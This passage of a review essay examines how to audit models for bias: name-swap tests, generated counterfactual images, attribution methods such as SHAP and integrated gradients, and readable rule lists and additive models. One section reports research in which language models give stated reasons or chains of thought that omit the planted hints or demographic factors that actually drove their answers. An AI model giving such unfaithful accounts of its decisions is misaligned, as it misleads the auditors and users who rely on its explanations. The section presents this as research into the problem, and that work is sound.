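More context does not always make bias worse. In the mortgage audit *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), which stated the applicant's race outright, differences in recommended interest rates were larger with the simple prompt than with the expanded one. Vohra and Ravikiran also used short prompts and found no significant gaps, but they tested newer models than Karvonen and Marks did, so their result does not show what adding company details would do. An auditor of an employer should therefore use that employer's own prompt, job descriptions and selection limits.

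The question also has to be realistic. A clinician who reviewed the emergency cases for *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, objected that triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away. A yes-or-no decision about such patients may reveal little about a system that ranks them.

### Whether changing a name changes race

Some scholars think the test rests on a mistaken idea of race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is not a separate attribute that a researcher can change without changing anything else about a person. Like many scholars, she believes that racial categories arose from practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law, and that they shape how people interpret someone's other characteristics. For example, listing membership of a Black engineers' society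 on a résumé may suggest different things about a Black applicant and a White one.

A test can change only the signs of race, such as names. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that defining discrimination as a response to these signs leaves out what makes it wrong. In her view, calling a decision discriminatory requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment. The dispute also matters in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* that some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment (the legal term for treating people differently because of race) as an outcome that race caused.

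Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that résumé experiments change a signal of race and do not need to change race itself. If an employer accepts a résumé with a White name and rejects the same résumé with a Black name, the employer has responded to what the name conveys. The test does not require imagining how the applicant's life would have gone as a White person. Earlier discrimination may have denied the applicant a better education, but the test deliberately holds qualifications fixed. Weinberger claims only that the test detects a certain kind of discrimination, and he thinks this is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed.

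This defends the narrow claim well, but it assumes that the names differ only in what they convey about race. According to *AgentFairBench*, some names signal race more strongly than others, and names also convey social class. A model that rejects someone with a Black name might be responding to class, or to both race and class. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing Black and White names that people associate with similar levels of education and income, and by varying class separately to measure its effect.

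Larger lists of names help too, because with only a few names, one unusual name can determine the result, however many résumés carry it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from a list based on voter and mortgage records. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that in an audit with 36 names, leaving out a single name reversed the direction of a gap by origin in 13 of 16 runs, although every gap that reversed had been small. Gao and colleagues allowed for repeated use of the same job posting when they calculated their intervals, but not for the choice of names, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

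Even with perfect names, a model can pass the test and still harm a group, because the test holds the other inputs fixed and misses any harm that comes through them. The hospital model that predicted spending did not use race, so changing only a patient's recorded race would have revealed no gap, even though Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

### When nobody knows what to change

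Names are easy to find and replace, but other signals are spread through the text. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from one of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, or two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. When given Meta's company details, models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige, but a correction the researchers had built from other signals of race reduced this gap too, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

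Ordinary prose can reveal identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research that found demographic information in the prose of anonymised résumés. An auditor could rewrite a paragraph in another dialect, but the new version might also sound more formal or more confident. X-rays that reveal race are even harder to test this way, because nobody has identified which part of the image an auditor would need to edit.

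An auditor can also have a computer search for a small change that reverses the decision, rather than choosing a change and measuring its effect. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in 2017 as a way to explain decisions to the people affected. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Such a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what might lead to a different decision, and the bank can give it without revealing its model.

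An explanation of this kind can be true and still conceal unfair treatment. Suppose a bank requires an income of £40,000, or £50,000 in certain postcodes. It rejects an applicant from one of those postcodes who earns £42,000. The bank can truthfully say that another £8,000 would have changed the decision. It could also have said that the applicant would have been accepted at an address outside those postcodes. One person's explanation may never mention this, but a paired-input test that changed only the postcode would reveal the difference across many applicants.

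### Generating altered images

A computer can also search for changes to an image, but changing pixels directly often produces a pattern that fools the classifier and is invisible to people. Researchers use generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, to make changes that people can interpret. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, did this for photographs of the retina, with classifiers that detected diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness.

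They used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. To alter a photograph, they added noise to it, stopping halfway so that some of the original remained, and then used the model to remove the noise. At each step of the removal, the diffusion model moved the picture towards a realistic retina, the classifier's gradients moved it towards the opposite diagnosis, and a penalty for distance kept it close to the original. The gradients measure how the classifier's output would change with each pixel, so this method generally needs access to the classifier's internals.

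Altered photographs of healthy eyes had added spots that resembled small haemorrhages and other signs of disease. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated photograph from sets of three, and chose correctly 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In a second test, five ophthalmologists diagnosed real photographs correctly 81% of the time and generated ones 78%. The researchers had chosen especially realistic pictures for that test, so the result may make the method look better than it is. They mainly wanted to make images for teaching and patient education, and they mention finding shortcuts only as a possible use.

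In 2023, Alex DeGrave and colleagues used generated images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look similar. For each classifier, they generated versions of skin photographs that changed its prediction. Generated images don't come with labels for what has changed, so they needed dermatologists to describe how the versions differed. Some differences were in the pigment of the lesion, which dermatologists also use for diagnosis. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect a diagnosis.

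### One change or several

A reversed prediction shows that the changes to the image, taken together, affected the classifier. If the generator changed both the lesion and the colour balance, the classifier may have responded to either or to the combination. The retinal study shows that this can be hard to avoid. Ilanchezian and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for distance from the original image and counted how often the classifier's diagnosis changed.

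| Penalty | Healthy images that switched to diseased | Diseased images that switched to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (weakest) | 100% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 0.7 (strongest) | 95.9% | 73% |

With a strong penalty, many diseased images kept visible lesions and their original diagnosis. At a penalty of 0.2, the lesions disappeared from most images, but the blood vessels also changed heavily. The pictures alone don't show whether the classifier had learned that diabetes affects the vessels or the generator just had more freedom to redraw them.

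The way the images are generated can also affect which features appear in them. Ilanchezian and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier gave the generator too little guidance, so they combined its gradients with those of a second classifier, trained to resist tiny misleading changes. Some features in the images may therefore reflect the second classifier. A missing feature is just as ambiguous. The generated images of advanced disease rarely showed large haemorrhages or laser scars, perhaps because the classifier did not use them or because the generator had too few examples to learn from. The researchers say their method does not formally guarantee that a generated image belongs to the intended class.

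*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose which parts of a heart scan to change. The software divides the scan into parts, such as the left ventricle's cavity and its muscular wall, and replaces only the selected parts with those from another patient. A doctor can then check whether a thinner wall makes a model less likely to predict high blood pressure, as it should. But the new wall may differ from the old one in brightness as well as thickness. Two medical experts who tried the software also doubted whether some of the combined hearts were realistic, because the parts of a heart depend on one another.

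To narrow down the cause, an auditor can measure other properties of the image before and after the change, such as vessel width, colour balance or the apparent type of camera. The auditor can also run the image through the generator without specifying a new diagnosis, to see how much the process itself changes the classifier's score, or restore one altered region at a time and see when the original diagnosis returns. To test the whole procedure, the auditor can train a classifier with a planted flaw, such as reliance on a mark in the corner, and check that the generated images reveal it.

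A simpler test may be possible once someone has named a likely cause. An auditor who suspects colour balance can adjust it in ordinary photographs, leave everything else unchanged and measure the effect on the classifier's scores. This is another paired-input test, in which the auditor has chosen the difference between the inputs and can describe it.

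## Explanations computed after the fact

An auditor can test whether colour balance affects a skin-cancer classifier, but only after someone suspects that it does. Several popular methods are meant to find the important inputs automatically. For a single prediction, they give each input feature an attribution, a number for its share in the prediction. For images, these numbers are usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest values. Researchers call such explanations post hoc because a separate calculation produces them after the model has made its prediction.

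### What the methods compute

The simplest saliency map shows the model's gradients, which also guided the changes to the retina photographs. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, so it can miss an input that matters. Suppose a loan score rises with income up to £40,000 and then levels off. For an applicant who earns £60,000, the gradient for income is zero, although the score would be much lower if the applicant earned £15,000.

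Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an entirely black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradients along the way. The attribution for feature i in a model F is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. If the baseline is an income of zero, the attribution to income for the applicant on £60,000 includes the whole rise in the score up to £40,000.

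Both methods need white-box access. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which only needs to query the model. LIME makes many altered versions of an input, for example by deleting words from a text or blanking out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the original.

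SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. Each feature receives its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the change in v(S) when the feature is added to those before it, averaged over all possible orders.

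Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among its features that has all three of these properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

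### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode, and gives one applicant these scores:

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.3 |
| Postcode only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 |

If income is included first, it adds 0.1 and postcode then adds 0.5. If postcode is included first, each adds 0.3. Income's average contribution is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, and postcode's is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4. These sum to 0.6, the difference between the starting score of 0.2 and the final score of 0.8.

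The averages don't show that income and postcode together add more to the score than the sum of what each adds alone. A model with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would produce the same attributions, even though each feature in that model adds the same amount regardless of the other. If the bank accepts scores of 0.35 or more, the original model would reject this applicant on income alone and the alternative would accept them. An auditor could tell the two models apart from the four scores, but not from the attributions alone.

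The 0.4 for postcode also doesn't show whether postcode is a proxy for race, whether it predicts repayment in another city or whether the bank may lawfully use it. The applicant can't conclude from the 0.2 for income that earning another £5,000 would raise the score, either.

### The choice of background data

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data and averages the results. The score of 0.3 for "income only" is therefore an average over many postcodes. The usual shortcut treats features as independent, so the software may combine incomes and postcodes that rarely occur together.

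The choice of background can reverse an explanation. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a model that adds up weighted inputs and treats them as independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and the applicant earns £40,000. Income gets +0.10 against a background of people who earn £30,000 on average, and −0.10 against people who earn £50,000 on average. Both numbers are correct, but a company that wanted to show that income helped the applicant could choose the poorer background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind.

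*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) shows a similar problem with partial dependence plots. To draw one, an auditor sets one input to the same value for everyone in a data set, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers. Only 23% of one gender applied for a job, compared with 63% of the other, so the applicants did not represent job seekers as a whole. A model fitted to the applicants produced a different curve for experience than a model fitted to all the job seekers.

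In the same simulation, the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. A curve averaged over both genders can look harmless, and the difference shows only when each gender has its own curve. Hansen and Loftus left SHAP and LIME to future work, but the loan example above shows that SHAP depends on its background data too.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

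A convincing saliency map may highlight a tumour only because tumours have sharp edges. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

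Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last image-processing layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it.

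The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test's results depend on the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, any map that highlights the object will look similar, whatever the network has learned. The original test can therefore fail a method unfairly. Passing it is also weak evidence, because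 a map can change with the network and still be wrong about what the network uses.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Auditors mostly want explanations to reveal shortcuts they don't know about. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether explanations would reveal them. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one answer. When they added the same signal to other images, the flawed models switched to that answer more than 85% of the time, and the sound models did so less than 10% of the time.

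They first compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, gradient maps scored 0.65 for the flawed model and 0.56 for the sound model, which ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the sound model's maps scored higher than the flawed model's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little reason to conclude that the model relied on it.

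If nobody knows about the tag, an auditor will probably look at images without one. On hand X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of the flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but by their own rule of thumb 0.37 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two sound models would differ.

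The study also tested two other families of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes, missed the blur, and raised no false alarms on sound models, but it cannot detect a concept that nobody thinks to supply. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It helped only if the user already knew to submit an image containing the shortcut. When 200 people used one method from each family, or no explanation, only concept activation led them to reliably reject a flawed model, and only when they knew what to look for.

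Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reach a more favourable conclusion using a classifier in place of a person. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to distinguish flawed networks from sound ones using the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

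| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

With the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on maps of images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class the signal had never marked. People see nothing unusual in such maps, so the explanations evidently contain information about the flaw that human readers miss.

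The two studies are compatible, and the second has limited practical value. Its classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, while a hospital usually has one model and an unknown flaw. The classifier may also have learned to recognise a side effect of training on marked images. To use this method, an auditor would have to guess the likely shortcuts, plant each one in many networks and hope the real flaw resembled one of them.

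A saliency map also cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model trained on images that included a planted patch. The model misclassified a test image without the patch, and Grad-CAM could not show the cause. A method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images highlighted the patch, and did so more strongly as the model relied on it more. That method requires the training data, which a company may not share.

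*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar difference when it applied SHAP to features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a model's internal activity. It measured how well SHAP picked out the features affected by a known edit, using 100 pairs of texts that differed only by that kind of edit. The AUROC was 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52, barely better than guessing, when it removed something.

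### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these failures can occur even with good software and careful users. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

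Suppose a model uses only income, and the baseline is a person who earns £20,000 and scores 0.3. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 0.7. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.4, whatever the model does at other incomes. In one model, the score might rise steadily with income, including after £40,000. In another, it might peak at 0.8 for an income of £30,000 and fall from there. A small pay rise would increase the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but the attribution is 0.4 in both.

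By the theorem, this can happen with any feature and any attribution. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, a sufficiently flexible family of models contains one that has both. If an auditor's rule for reading attributions is right at least 90% of the time about every model in which more income helps, it must be wrong at least 90% of the time about some model in which more income hurts. Over the whole family, no rule offers a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than tossing a possibly biased coin. Neural networks are usually flexible enough for the theorem to apply. Models that just add up weighted inputs are not, and attributions can recover their behaviour.

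This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might never produce the models it depends on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether explanations of individual cases could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to modest changes in that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

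The experiment on the direction of change may be somewhat unfair to SHAP, because it used only the attribution and ignored whether the person was above or below average on the feature. In the earlier example, the applicant on £40,000 got an attribution of −0.10 against a richer background, even though more income would have raised the score. Someone who knew the background average could have worked out that more income would help. This may also be why integrated gradients tended to do better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since nobody can be below the minimum. The objection does not affect the theorem, which allows the auditor to know both the applicant's details and the baseline.

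An auditor can often answer such questions by querying the model directly. To find out whether a small raise would help, the auditor can enter a slightly higher income and see what happens. To find out whether the model responds to a feature at all, the auditor can try random values near the original and look for any change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes if the output cannot change faster than some rate L. To detect a change of size ε within a distance δ, n queries succeed with probability

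1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For a change of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, with L equal to 1, each query has a 40% chance of success and five queries have a 92% chance. If the model ignores the feature, the test never wrongly reports that the model uses it. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. Checking ten pixels of a watermark together takes about 20,000 queries, which is still practical for many models, but the auditor has to know which ten pixels to check.

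### Attributions as evidence of discrimination

Attributions can still answer some questions about groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the mathematical properties of Shapley values to test whether features contribute unequally to predictions, and claims guarantees for such audits. A guarantee of this kind is plausible because of completeness, the property that each score is the sum of its attributions and a constant. If two groups have the same joint distribution of attributions, measured against the same background, they must therefore have the same distribution of scores. This is compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what would happen if someone's inputs changed.

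Showing that a model uses a proxy is harder. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews cases in which proxies receive the attribution that would otherwise go to race or sex, so that a discriminatory model appears to rely on neutral features. In the loan model, race would get no attribution because it is not an input. The 0.4 would go to postcode, and the auditor would need other data to find out how closely postcode correlates with race.

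SHAP rankings can also be unstable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a lender that trains the same kind of model twice on the same data with different random starting points. SHAP may rank income first in one model and debt-to-income ratio first in the other, so the reason given to a rejected applicant would depend on the training run. The paper proves that for pairs of such features, an audit that uses SHAP rankings to look for proxies flags one about half the time.

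The coin flip determines which model the lender ends up with. Two models trained from different starting points may actually rely on different features, and an audit could describe both correctly. The result is therefore a stronger objection to general claims about a type of model than to an audit of one deployed model. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions. This gives a more stable description of what the data support, but a rejected applicant needs to know about the model the lender used.

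### Reasons that a language model gives

A language model can explain a decision in plain English, which is easier to read than a list of attributions. But it generates the explanation as it generates any other text, and the stated reasons may not have affected the decision. In the hiring tests, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations left out race and sex.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. They can't observe this directly, so *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a practical test. The test makes one change to the input, such as adding the word "secretly" to a sentence about someone staying late at work, and checks whether the decision changes. The explanation passes if it mentions an added word that changed the decision or omits one that didn't.

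In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and wrote plausible reasoning that did not mention the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalising answers based on superficial cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They put hints about the answer into the prompts, and models that used a hint often did not mention it.

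These experiments used planted hints, which might make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no hints and still found unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and give a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the study used only one kind of hint.

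Newer research tests whether stated reasons have any connection to the decision. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between short profiles of films or people and state what a rejected profile lacked. If a model's stated reason was a missing date of death, for example, he added a sentence giving the date and had the model choose again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile.

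In 387 cases with three models and four options, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the difference was not statistically significant with six options, or with three other models. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile that the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned, so an auditor who skipped the control would overestimate the effect of the stated reason. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

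Larger models seem to do better on a related test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to edit a text so that its own answer would change, then checks whether the answer changes. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the success rate.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest case for stated reasons. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

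(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are 80% accurate without an explanation and 86% accurate with one, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Unlike the study of edited texts, this one found no clear advantage for larger commercial models.

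Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An auditor who accepted the stated principle would have missed that the victims' sex affected the choice.

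Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models systematically conceal social bias. When models guessed people's incomes from census data, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. This result is reassuring for short, simple profiles, but Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in commercial models only when they used more realistic prompts. An explanation can also predict most decisions well while omitting a factor that changes only a few of them.

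An auditor can still use a stated reason to decide what to test. If the stated reason is a résumé's outdated format, as it was with Claude 4 Sonnet, the auditor can update the format and see whether the decision changes, then restore the old format and change only the name.

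## Readable models, and whether people catch their errors

A stated reason or an attribution may differ from what the model did, so an auditor has to test it. That test would be unnecessary if the model were simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models wherever they can. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject. For tabular data, this often means using few variables, or requiring that more debt never improve a credit score.

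### The case against separate explanations

An explanation that matched a black-box model on every input would be a complete copy of it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation for a single case can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

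An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history. Her objection does not apply to ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which required no assumptions about how COMPAS works.

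She adds that people who can't trust an explanation can't trust the black box either. This doesn't follow, because a hospital can have good validation results for a model with poor explanations, the situation Durán and Jongsma defend.

Her points about everyday use are more convincing. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider it separately, but many may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data, and anyone in court will find it hard to see whether the error changed the score.

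### Lists, points and curves

Rudin offers a rule list as an alternative to COMPAS. A program called CORELS learned the list from the Florida data. The user starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits.

| Line | Person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
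| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

Rudin reports that the list has about the same error rates as COMPAS. Anyone can see that it flags a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not a woman of the same age and record, so people can start debating that difference at once. An auditor would need many queries to find something similar in COMPAS. People would still have to debate false positives, because the share of people who are arrested again differs between groups, and so Chouldechova's result applies to a list of three rules as much as to a secret formula.

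CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses theorems to discard most of them untested. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. A decision tree is similar to a rule list. A person answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path to a final answer amounts to one rule.

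A scoring system makes a prediction by adding up points. A computer program built one to predict arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. Two other items about past arrests can add a point each. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. A judge could work out on paper that a 22-year-old with two prior arrests and neither of the other items has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%.

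Generalized additive models replace the points with curves. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes them as a sum of functions that each use one variable. For a risk p, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M).

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that the program learns for one variable, such as age. The left side is the log odds. If a patient's risk is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A curve that adds 0.69 to the log odds doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a risk of 18%. A curve can take almost any shape, so the model can learn that risk rises slowly up to some age and quickly afterwards. People can still read the model one curve at a time, because a given age adds the same amount whatever the patient's other values are. Some versions also include terms for pairs of variables, which people can view as coloured grids.

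### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known success of a readable model comes from research on pneumonia, which killed about 10% of the patients studied. Doctors want to know which patients can safely go home with antibiotics and which need a hospital bed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used additive models to predict the risk of death, and one term lowered the predicted risk for patients with a history of asthma.

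The lower risk for patients with asthma looked wrong because asthma is a lung disease. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, the researchers checked the data and concluded that these patients typically get prompt and aggressive treatment, which probably explained their lower risk. The model had learned something true about past patients, but using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous because it would have sent people with asthma home, when earlier patients had survived with intensive care.

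The usual tests would not have exposed this. The held-out patients with asthma had also received prompt treatment, so the model's low risk predictions were accurate for them. Removing the asthma term would probably have slightly worsened the model's score on such a test. External validation would also have missed the problem at any hospital that treated asthma urgently. Caruana (2017) told an audience that even a medical model with an AUROC of 0.95 on data from a million patients would not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

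Additive models are easy to edit. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software that lets users redraw the model's curves. In its pneumonia example, the user resets the asthma term so that the model gives patients with asthma an average risk. The user also replaces a jump in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87 with a straight line, because the jump could lead hospitals to turn away patients a few years younger. Average risk is a safer assumption for asthma than low risk, but it is still a guess, and patients with asthma probably have an above-average risk without prompt treatment. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* instead suggests adding a variable that accounts for the earlier treatment and retraining the model. The asthma term would then probably show a higher risk.

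Another curve was harder to judge. The model gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually robust, or doctors may treat them more intensively. *GAM Changer* (2021) points out that finding the true effect of age would take causal experiments and further analysis. Doctors can see that the curve is odd, but they can't tell from it whether to change it.

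They caught the asthma pattern because they already knew that asthma harms the lungs and that hospitals treat it urgently. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a similar example from intensive care, where a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. Anyone who knows that priests visit dying patients can see the problem with relying on that. If the variable were an obscure protein, or the histogram of grey values that reveals race in an X-ray, a reader would not know what the curve should look like.

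A reader also has little reason to question a curve that looks right. If the hospital model that predicted spending had been additive, its curves would have shown costs rising with each illness, as everyone expects. The bias came from using spending as the label, which no curve would have revealed. Epic's first sepsis model is a more encouraging case, because a doctor allowed to read it could have noticed and questioned the antibiotic orders among its inputs.

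### What readability costs in accuracy

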